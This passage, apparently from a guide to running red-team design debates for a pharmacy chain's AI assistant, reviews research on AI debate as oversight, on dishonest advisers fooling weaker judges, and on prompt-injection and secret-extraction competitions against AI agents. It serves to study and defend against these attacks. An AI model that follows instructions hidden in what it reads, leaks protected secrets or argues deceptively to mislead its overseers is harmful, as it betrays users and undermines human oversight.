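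The threshold for upholding a finding is higher when delay also harms patients. Suppose the red team says that thieves could order insulin, and the only repair is a filter that would also block some genuine orders. If wrongly dismissing the finding is only twice as bad as wrongly upholding it, the judges should uphold it only if the probability that it is correct is at least one in three.

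## Whether opposed argument helps a judge reach the right verdict

A panel can score every finding carefully and still reach the wrong verdict. In a real design debate, nobody knows how often this happens because nobody has a complete list of the design's flaws to check the rulings against. Researchers can measure it in a simpler setting by choosing questions whose answers they know, having advisers argue before a judge who doesn't know the answers, and counting how often the judge is right.

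Studies of debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed. In many of the experiments, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. If the pharmacy chain's designers present their safeguards to the board with nobody there to contradict them, the board is relying on consultancy.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

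In early experiments, debates between humans limited to one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debating team. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty for another round.

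Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The debates were also about a third shorter. Each judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge who says 50% at once and goes home scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the average judge who listened to a consultant would have scored better by refusing to listen.

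Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had every reason to quote that evidence. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had left out useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before anyone could answer a lie. A design debate can prevent the second kind of mistake by guaranteeing a reply before any ruling. Judges were also overconfident at the top of the scale. When they gave an answer at least a 95% chance of being correct, they were right 88% of the time.

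Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, and the mix of debaters changed in between, which weakens the comparison. The researchers also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the adviser, and found no significant difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and was poor at deceiving judges. Judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

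A year later, more capable models and more careful selection of their arguments gave debate a clear advantage. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story and question. Two copies of a language model argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, while a consultant got 300 words so that the judge read the same amount in total. The table shows how often judges were right in each experiment.

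| Judges and advisers | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human judges, human advisers (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Human judges, GPT-4 as adviser (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Human judges, GPT-4-Turbo as adviser (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo as judge and adviser (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges could also tell when to distrust their own verdicts. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. A safety panel can likewise set aside the rulings it is unsure of and run tests on those questions. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers. This doesn't count against cross-examination by the red team, because the judges hadn't read the story they were asking about,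 whereas the red team has read the design.

All these results depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell.

### When the judge can see everything

The judges of a design debate can read the whole design, so experiments that hide a text from the judge may exaggerate how much debate would help them. Kenton and colleagues tested nine sets of questions. Three resembled the earlier work, with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model than the debaters.

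Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, but it did not always beat giving the judge no help. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though judges who could read the article did better still without a debate. When nothing was hidden, the two judges moderately weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate, while the weakest judge and a judge as strong as the debaters did worse with it. The panel for the pharmacy's assistant should therefore read the design before hearing anyone argue about it.

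An adviser normally chooses what to argue for and is normally right. Kenton and colleagues tested this case too. On the questions with no hidden text or pictures, the adviser picked the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right equally often but would miss every mistake. Judges in consultancy, where the adviser argues unopposed, came close to doing this because they found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debates, judges noticed far more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Anyone who holds design debates should therefore expect to delay a few sound designs.

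The most recent results come from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their set-up is closer to a design debate, because one model proposes a solution, a second model criticises it, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The critic reads the solution before responding and may agree with it. The tasks are programming problems and logic puzzles, and a later version of the study adds mathematics.

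The results use a measure called macro-F1. For each kind of verdict ("correct" and "incorrect"), let *P* be the share of those verdicts that are right, and *R* the share of such cases that the judge identifies. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 60.8% of solutions are correct and a judge approves everything. Accuracy is 60.8%, which sounds tolerable. F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is only 0.378. The measure punishes a judge who never says no.

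The table gives the scores from the later version. Each row names the model that proposes and criticises, then the model that judges.

| Task and models | Solution alone | Solution defended, no critic | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
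| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as gains for debate over an unopposed defence. In one of these, a mathematics row, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a full debate, 0.682 after an unopposed defence, and 0.750 when given only the solution. Debate counts as a gain there only because the unopposed defence lowered the score. In all three mathematics rows, the judge did worse with an unopposed defence than with the solution alone. The chain's board may be better off reading the design without a presentation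 from its designers.

The later version of the study attributes the failures to judges falling below a threshold of ability, which varies by subject. Judges below the threshold summarise the critic's argument instead of checking it. The earlier version says that a judge's general ability doesn't predict the result. Instead, it says the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed on the code tasks, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. Eight pairings of models are too few to separate the two explanations, since both fit the weaker judges' failures.

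Even the good judges may have followed the critic more than they checked its claims. The judge in the stronger Qwen pair was correct in 87.5% of cases when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, which explains part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's conclusion without checking it, although they had been told to verify the solution themselves. A panel that defers to its red team in this way is no more accurate than the red team.

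One reader of the study objected that macro-F1 favours judges who say yes and no about equally often, and that debate makes judges do that. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, and the five gains remained, at between 6 and 14 percentage points. The same reader argued that a critic who may agree with the proposer is a grading aid and not an opponent. The researchers accept that their format isn't adversarial. A red team paid to find flaws differs from that critic because it has a reason to raise objections it doesn't believe.

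### How many rounds are worth having

In these experiments, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the earlier version of the study, judges in the pairings that gained from debate gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94–99% of the questions. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one. They also found no significant difference between debates where the debaters spoke at the same time and those where they took turns, so speaking last gave little advantage with these judges.

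In a half-day exercise, it is reasonable for the panel to hear more findings with less argument about each if the critic is honest. A red team that gains from every upheld finding is less reliable, and the blue team's reply is the panel's main protection against a false one. The human judges who stopped after one round in the New York experiment are another reason to be cautious about cutting argument. One reply to each contested finding seems worth the time, but a fifth exchange probably isn't.

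### Arguments selected to please the judge

A blue team can rehearse its case before a friendly panel, keep the passages the panel found convincing and rewrite the rest. Each rehearsal makes the case more convincing but doesn't necessarily make the design safer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied AI systems under similar pressure to convince a judge. It used best-of-*N*, a method in which a model writes many solutions to a problem, a judge scores them, and the highest-scoring one is selected.

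The pressure grows quickly. Suppose a pool holds *K* solutions, ranked from 1 for the least convincing to *K* for the most. If someone draws *n* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the most convincing, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked *r* is

(*r*/*K*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*K*)^*n*

A single random draw from a pool of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of picking the most convincing one, and ten draws with replacement have an 18% chance of including it. If that solution is convincing because it contains a mistake the judge can't see, selecting the most convincing of the ten makes the judge more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

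This happened on ten programming problems. As Arcadia Alignment selected harder for the judge's approval, the judge accepted more solutions, and fewer of the selected solutions were correct. Adding a critic reversed this. The judge became harder to please, and selection now raised the share of correct solutions. A rebuttal from the proposer raised it further. In the ideal version of this game, the proposer looks for the solution *a* that does best against the most damaging critique *c*,

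max over *a* of min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*)

where *J* is the judge's score after reading both. In practice an ordinary critique did the job. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no clear difference.

Ten problems is a very small sample, and the study's main analysis used 28 in total, including logic puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the proofs, the rebuttal made the results worse, since the judge accepted more solutions and fewer of them were right. The study measures how good the selected solutions are, not how often the judge is right. For a design debate, it supports the modest advice to have somebody criticise the safety case in every rehearsal as well as in the debate itself.

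One of the study's published examples shows that a right verdict can rest on bad reasoning. A program had to calculate the average length of a random walk. In one small case, a walker starts at the middle of three points in a row and moves to a neighbouring point at random until it has visited both ends. The correct average is 5 moves, but the program's formula gives 6. One critique also gave 6, so it had no counterexample, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. Another critique incorrectly gave 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

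The true average is 5. The first move reaches one end, and every two moves after that have an even chance of reaching the other end, so the walker needs two such pairs on average. The judge was right to reject the program, which was faulty, but it relied on a wrong calculation. It had to answer in one word, without any working. A human panel that hears a number stated confidently during a live session is in a similar position, so one of its members should check the calculation.

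### Flaws that neither side can find

Opposed argument can only help if the opponent can find the flaw, which Barnes couldn't do in the debate about water pipes. Researchers call the kind of argument Barnes faced an obfuscated argument. Its author breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, and the mistake is in a step that is easy to write but extremely hard to refute.

Suppose an argument has a hundred steps, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. The opponent has to attack one step and has a 1% chance of choosing the false one, so the dishonest side wins 99% of the time. An honest argument with a hundred true steps would look the same to the judge.

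This can happen without any dishonesty. The pharmacy's output filter might check a customer's medicines against a supplier's table of 4,000 dangerous combinations, one of which is wrong. The red team can say that a table that long must contain a mistake, but this isn't a finding, because nobody can answer or test it. If the red team checks 100 entries at random, it has a 2.5% chance of finding the error.

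Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a reply to obfuscated arguments in 2025, called prover–estimator debate. As Guan and Hou (2026) describe it in *When Debate Fails*, it works like this:

1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the one whose probability she thinks is most mistaken, and the debate continues there.
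4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted checker decides whether it is true, and the result determines the rewards.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example with a hundred steps, it can give each step a probability of 99%. That is accurate, so the prover gains nothing by disputing it. But if the steps are independent, the probability that all hundred are true is only about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

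But an honest argument with a hundred true steps may get the same 99% probability for each step and also fail. The theory therefore adds a stability condition, which requires that small changes in the steps' probabilities not change the conclusion much. An honest prover has to find an argument that still holds despite a little doubt about each step. The same condition makes sense for a safety case. If the filter's table is only one of several reasons to think that a dangerous combination won't reach a patient, the panel can accept some doubt about the table.

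Guan and Hou tried to train language models to play this game. The prover and estimator both began as a small model with about a billion parameters, and they argued about stories like those in the earlier experiments. A much stronger model served as the checker. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after each batch of debates to give probabilities with a better Brier score, and they trained the prover, less often, to earn more reward. If the theory applied to these models, the estimator's probabilities should have become more accurate and the prover should have learned to make honest, well-built arguments.

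The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60%, and the prover's reward stayed mostly below zero. In a transcript from a model with three billion parameters, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%. Models with up to eight billion parameters did no better.

The abstract describes models that learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the results mostly show that the models learned almost nothing. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can achieve. The small models and shallow debates they list as limitations may be a simpler cause. They also included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment leaves open whether the method defeats obfuscated arguments.

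A human panel can use a cruder remedy and disregard any blue-team argument that nobody in the room can check, since the blue team has the burden of proof in a design debate. The designers then have to simplify the argument or find other evidence. This will sometimes penalise a sound design for being complicated, which seems acceptable for a product that handles people's medicines.

### What persuasive skill does to a verdict

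Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive advisers make judges more or less accurate. They made models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted a judge would prefer. In debates, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

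Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the first result. Stronger debaters raised accuracy a little when the text was hidden from the judge, but there was no clear trend when it wasn't. Skill is therefore probably harmless, and may be useful, when both sides have it, but it is dangerous when only one side does, because the debate is then close to a consultancy.

Such a mismatch is now easy to create. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results measure how far people were persuaded, not whether they came closer to a right answer. But they mean that a panel can no longer take its own conviction as a sign that experts have done careful work. If the pharmacy's designers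 let an AI system write their safety case and the red team writes its findings without one, the panel may approve the design because the safety case reads better.

Both teams should therefore have the same tools. The judges should base each ruling on a passage in the frozen file or on a reproducible result, because a team can't strengthen either one by writing well.

### Language models as attacker, defender and judge

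In Asad, Obadinma and colleagues' *RedDebate* (2025), language models play all the roles in a debate about safety itself. Several models each respond to a harmful request, then criticise each other's responses and try again over several rounds. A separate evaluator then labels every response as safe or unsafe. If any response was unsafe, another model writes down what went wrong, and the debaters can consult this note in later debates.

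Asad and colleagues tested debates with different sets of roles. In one version, a "devil" attacks every response and an "angel" supports it, whether or not it is safe. In another, a questioner asks the debaters for evidence and examples, because the researchers had noticed that models seldom revised their responses unless challenged. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, debate alone reduced unsafe responses by up to 17.7%, and debate with a memory of past mistakes reduced them by more than 23.5%.

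The error rate behind these figures counts unsafe responses from all rounds together, so it doesn't show how much each extra round contributed. It would also fall if the models started refusing harmless requests.

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a debate to grade a finished response. A critic identifies possible violations and proposes a risk level, a defender offers a more innocent reading, and a judge gives a score from one to ten. Small models tend to wander off the subject in long exchanges, so the system first selects the five aspects of safety that matter most for the response, and both sides must keep to them. When people debate, a chair can use the threat model to keep them on the subject.

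To test their judge, Lin and colleagues built HAJailBench, a collection of 11,100 AI model responses to attempts to elicit harmful content, each scored by people. With a small model, Qwen3-14B, in all the debating roles, the framework's verdicts agreed with the human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. An earlier multi-agent system reached 0.55 with the same model. GPT-4o, a larger model, reached 0.76 without debate, at a little over twice the cost. A few rounds produced most of the gain from debate, and the system stops early if the two sides agree on the level of risk or begin to repeat themselves.

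Both systems evaluate one response to one request, not a whole design, and the models can read everything relevant in a few seconds. The pharmacy could use such a judge to grade thousands of the assistant's answers about doses, but the judge wouldn't detect that no pharmacist is on duty at two in the morning.

### One right answer or an unknown number of flaws

Most of the judges in these experiments had an easier task than a safety panel. They chose between two answers or decided whether one solution was correct, and the experimenters knew the correct answer. A design has an unknown number of flaws, and the panel rules only on the ones the red team raises.

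Suppose the pharmacy's design contains 20 serious flaws, the red team finds eight, and the panel upholds seven of them. The panel is right on 88% of the real flaws it hears about, which matches the best result for human judges, but the debate has identified only 35% of the flaws in the design. If the red team had found 16 and the panel had upheld 12, the panel's accuracy would be lower, at 75%, but patients would be considerably safer because the debate would have identified five more flaws. Judges' accuracy doesn't measure this difference, which depends on the flaws the red team thought of.

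The judges in the New York experiment also started with no opinion about the story. Michael and colleagues did not test whether debate works when the judge wants one side to win, as a director might after announcing the assistant's launch date.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Research on human groups comes closer to measuring the objections critics come up with, because many of its tasks have no single right answer. Researchers distinguish two ways of organising opposition. In devil's advocacy, somebody criticises a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, a second group builds a rival plan from contrary assumptions and debates it against the first. A red team in a design debate practises a form of devil's advocacy.

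Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with discussion aimed at consensus. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Schwenk (1990), in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy worked better than simply taking an expert's advice, but that neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry was clearly better than the other.

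A red team can use the helpful part of dialectical inquiry without designing a rival assistant. It can list the assumptions it would make about customers, pharmacists and couriers before reading the blue team's file, then compare them with the blue team's assumptions. If the red team has written "families share passwords" and the designers have assumed that only the patient logs in, the difference points to a finding.

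Who plays the critic may matter more than the method. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group with people who had merely taken the role. Sincere dissent stimulated the group's thinking more than any version of the devil's advocate tested. People can easily discount objections from a colleague they know is playing a part, and they can go back to agreeing after the meeting.

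This is a problem for design debates, which assign people to the red team. The chain can reduce it by asking its staff privately, a few weeks beforehand, which safeguard they trust least and why. The night pharmacist who has complained about the rota since spring is a better choice for the red team than a volunteer from marketing. She may need protection, because she has to keep working with the designers after the debate. In the 1986 experiment, people in the consensus groups were happier with their group and more eager to keep working with it than people whose groups had argued.

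## Testing the disputed points and deciding when to stop

A panel's ruling on a finding is partly a prediction about what the system will do, which can often be tested by running the system. In the pharmacy debate, a designer admitted under cross-examination that he knew of no rule to hold back a parcel whose order was still in the review queue. He has since asked the programmers, who believe the warehouse software won't print a courier label for such an order. The red team doubts it. Further argument would waste time, because nobody in the room knows what the software does.

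### Turning a finding into a test

Before the test, both sides sign a page that says what they expect and what would prove them wrong.

| Entry | What both sides sign |
| --- | --- |
| Red team's prediction | At least one unchecked order has a courier label after an hour |
| Blue team's prediction | No unchecked order has a label |
| Conditions | A copy of the ordering system, with the version numbers in the frozen file. Unusual orders arrive at a steady 300 an hour, and six pharmacists spend three minutes on each |
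| Meaning of "checked" | A pharmacist has opened the patient's record and entered a decision |
| Result | One labelled, unchecked order confirms the finding, and none refutes it for these conditions |
| Void test | The copy crashes, or the pharmacists check fewer than 100 orders |

The definitions matter because the same event can count as a success under one rule and a failure under another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people tried to make AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) follow an attacker's instructions. On the contest platform, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. In the main part of the paper, an attack counts as a success if it achieved the attacker's task, whether or not the agent finished the user's.

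In the pharmacy's test, orders arrive at five a minute and the pharmacists check two a minute. After an hour, they have checked 120 orders, 150 are waiting, and another 30 have courier labels but were never checked. The red team was right, but for a reason it hadn't thought of. A programmer had added a setting that releases any order after half an hour in the queue, so that patients wouldn't wait all day. The oldest waiting orders reach that limit 50 minutes into the test, and from then on the software releases three unchecked orders a minute.

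The judges have now ruled, so the designers may change the design. If they only removed the setting, 180 orders would be in the queue after an hour, and six pharmacists would need another 90 minutes to clear them even if no more arrived. That delay would harm a patient who needs insulin. Keeping up with 300 orders an hour takes 15 pharmacists, so the designers remove the setting and also send part of the queue to pharmacists at other branches.

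The repeat test starts with the original conditions, but the designers know those and could pass with a repair that works only under them. The red team therefore adds a variation that the designers haven't seen, such as a burst of 100 orders in ten minutes. It also measures the longest wait for an urgent medicine and repeats any earlier test that involved the queue. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes repair and retest on a larger scale, in a contest to manipulate an AI email assistant. The contest's second phase used improved defences, some of which the organisers had updated with data from the first.

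The page should also say how many attempts the testers will make, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. One run may be enough for an ordering system that does the same thing every time. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often testers can trigger a flaw again in independent trials, and has experts check a sample of reported flaws for false alarms. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), AI agents search software for flaws, and a claimed flaw counts only after a server has replayed the agent's input and confirmed the crash.

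### Competitions between defenders and attackers

Several competitions have let designers submit a defence and then invited other people to break it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, held at a conference on trustworthy machine learning. Defenders had to stop a language model from revealing a secret six-character code. They could write instructions for the model and filter its answers with an ordinary program, a second language model or both. The organisers also tested whether each defended model could still do ordinary tasks, because a model that refuses every request would also protect the code. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences.

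Attackers first practised on copies with random secrets, as often as they liked. In the scored phase each secret was fixed, and a team had ten guesses at it. The score for breaking a defence was

(max(0, 1050 − 50*c*) + *b*) × 0.85^*k*

where *c* is the number of conversations the team started with that defence, *b* is a bonus of up to 200 points for getting there early, and *k* is the number of teams that broke it in the end. If two teams broke a defence, the faster one, after three conversations, scored (1050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85², or about 795. The formula rewarded attackers for breaking defences that few others could break. The best defence was the one that the fewest attackers broke.

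Attackers extracted a secret in only 4% of their 137,063 conversations, but all 44 defences failed at least once. Each defence faced about 3,100 conversations on average. If each of those conversations had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, independently of the others, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one succeeded.

The models in that contest, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old, but newer models show the same pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest with 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in which attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about an earlier contest with 22 models, explains that even a low rate is worrying because one success can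 compromise an entire system.

Amazon's four tournaments gave both sides time to learn from each other. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes how five university teams built automatic attackers and five others built defended coding assistants from the same starting model. The attackers tried to obtain insecure code or help with cyberattacks. In each tournament, every attacker had 200 conversations of at most five exchanges with every defender. A program scanned the assistant's code for known kinds of weakness. If it found none, three security experts voted on whether the assistant had gone along with a malicious request.

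A defender's score was

*D* × (*U* / 100)⁴

where *D* is the percentage of attacks it withstood and *U* is its usefulness as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100. A defender that withstands 95% of attacks but keeps only 80% of its usefulness scores 39, while one that withstands 80% and loses no usefulness scores 80. The pharmacy could use a similar penalty for safeguards that stop diabetics from ordering insulin. For attackers, the organisers multiplied the success rate by a measure of variety, so that a team gained less by repeating one attack.

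Rankings changed considerably from one tournament to the next, especially among attackers. Goyal and colleagues think this was partly because successful attackers had revealed their best attacks and the defenders then prepared for them. If only the final tournament counted, teams would have a reason to hide their best attacks until the end, so the organisers suggest counting every tournament. Later in the contest, attackers also concentrated on insecure code because it was easier to obtain. Scoring attackers by the harmonic mean of their success rates for the different kinds of harm would discourage this. An attacker with rates of 60% and 5% has an ordinary average of 32.5% but a harmonic mean of 9.2%.

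A team from the University of Illinois came first among the defenders, according to the ACTION Institute, which had two members on the team. In an interview published by the Czech university CTU, its second-placed team found it hard to say why they had lost, because the organisers had not yet released detailed scores. A blue team in a design debate needs the result of each test to know what to repair.

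The DEF CON exercise tested the documentation of the OLMo model as much as the model itself. According to McGregor and colleagues, participants submitted 200 reports in two days, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The organisers had deliberately included claims in the documentation that were too ambitious to be true. Some were about rates, such as the claim that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. That example comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University whose own entrant won the prize for the best single submission.

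A single bad answer can't refute a claim that the model refuses 95% of the time, because 20 independent questions would produce one failure on average even if the claim were true. Four or more failures would happen only about 1.6% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the claim. For the finding about legal advice, CSET's entrant first submitted eight questions, the panel asked for 20, and the entrant won the prize after submitting twelve more. The panel was right to ask. Questions that an attacker has chosen because they work show that a whole category of use is unsafe, although they don't show how often the model fails with ordinary users.

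The organisers' software also recorded every question and answer, so that participants couldn't submit only the failures and claim that the model always behaved that way. The judges still found several reports whose arguments didn't match the recorded data.

Running the defences measured how often they failed, which no debate could have done, but people still had to judge the results. In Amazon's tournament, the experts awarded 593 conversations to the attacker, 369 of them by two votes to one. They could see exactly what the assistant had written but still disagreed about whether it was harmful.

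### When the attackers find nothing

A red team with no more findings may have run out of flaws, or it may have run out of time, skill or interest. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to measure how much its silence is worth. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the red team reports a serious flaw when the design is unsafe, and *q*₀ the probability that it does so when the design is safe. If it reports nothing, the odds that the design is unsafe change by a factor of

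(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

Suppose the judges start at even odds that a design is unsafe, and the panel would wrongly accept a serious finding against a safe design 5% of the time. If a tired red team that would expose an unsafe design half the time produces no accepted finding, the probability that the design is unsafe falls from 50% to about 34%. With an excellent red team that would expose it 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 10%. If a red team is equally likely to report a flaw in a safe design and an unsafe one, the lack of a report doesn't change the probability.

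Few organisations know their red team's *q*₁. The chain could estimate it by having someone outside both teams plant ten serious flaws in a copy of the design. A red team that finds only three of them will probably miss real flaws too. Even finding all ten isn't conclusive, because the person who planted them could only use flaws she could imagine.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two red teams that work separately can give a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. The method, known as capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

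Let the first team find *n*₁ flaws and the second *n*₂, with *m* in common. The estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If the pharmacy's two teams find 12 and 10 flaws, with six in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The second team found six of the first team's 12, which suggests it finds about half of all flaws, so its ten are about half of the total. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws, so about four remain unfound.

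*Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying the method to software inspections. It also gives a corrected formula that works when the teams have no flaws in common:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

This gives 19.4 for the pharmacy. The correction can't replace missing information, though. In that paper's example, one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 flaws, and the formula gives a total of 12. Taken at face value, that would mean the second reviewer missed nothing, but there were no other findings to compare with hers.

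The estimate of 20 assumes that the teams worked independently on the same design, that each team was equally likely to find any of the flaws, and that the judges correctly recognised which findings were the same. The estimate is sensitive to matching errors. If the judges had matched five pairs of findings instead of six, the simple formula would give 24 flaws, with seven unknown. With seven pairs, it would give about 17, with two unknown.

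Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the design has ten obvious flaws, each of which either team finds 90% of the time, and 20 obscure ones, each of which either team finds 10% of the time. On average, each team finds 11 flaws, and about 8.3 of them are the same. The formula gives 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 14.6 flaws. Since the teams know of 13.7 between them, the panel would conclude that only about one is left. But the design has 30, so about 16 remain. Nearly all the overlap comes from the obvious flaws, so it is poor evidence that the teams have found most of the obscure ones.

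The estimate will instead be too high if one team studies the filters and the other studies deliveries, because they will find few of the same flaws. Statisticians have developed models for some of these problems. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) compares models that allow some flaws to be harder to find than others, some testers to be better than others, or both. More teams also help. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. But whichever model the chain uses, the data will contain no sign of a flaw that every inspector is certain to miss.

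The chain should therefore treat a high estimate, such as four unknown flaws, as a reason to keep looking, but it should distrust a low one. An estimate of zero may only mean that both teams think alike.

### What 300 failed attacks show

The other common estimate applies when testers repeat an attack many times and it never works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

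*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is about 3/*n* for *n* attempts, or about 1% for 300. Kaur calculates that the exact requirement for a 1% rate is 299 clean trials.

The bound is often less reassuring than it seems. If customers ask the pharmacy's assistant 10,000 questions a day about doses, a 1% error rate means 100 wrong answers a day. The testers would need about 300,000 trials without an error to bring the bound down to one in 100,000. Small tests give only a loose bound. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes Security Arena, a competition with 21 submitted attackers and 20 submitted defenders. In the organisers' own baseline trials, which ran each of the 21 scenarios 50 times, the attacker never succeeded in three scenarios. Its true success rate in any of those three could still be almost 6%.

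Kaur also asks whether a clean result, with no failures, is stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose the judges want to know whether the harm rate is *p* or half of *p*, and they have 520 trials. The clean result is stronger evidence if *p* is above about 0.13%, and the single failure is stronger if *p* is below that. When *p* is 1%, the higher rate would produce about five failures and the lower rate about two or three, so even one failure is evidence for the lower rate. When *p* is 0.01%, a clean result is likely under either rate and is almost no evidence for one over the other, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. If the designers claim that a harm cannot happen at all, one reproduced failure refutes that claim, however low the harm rate is.

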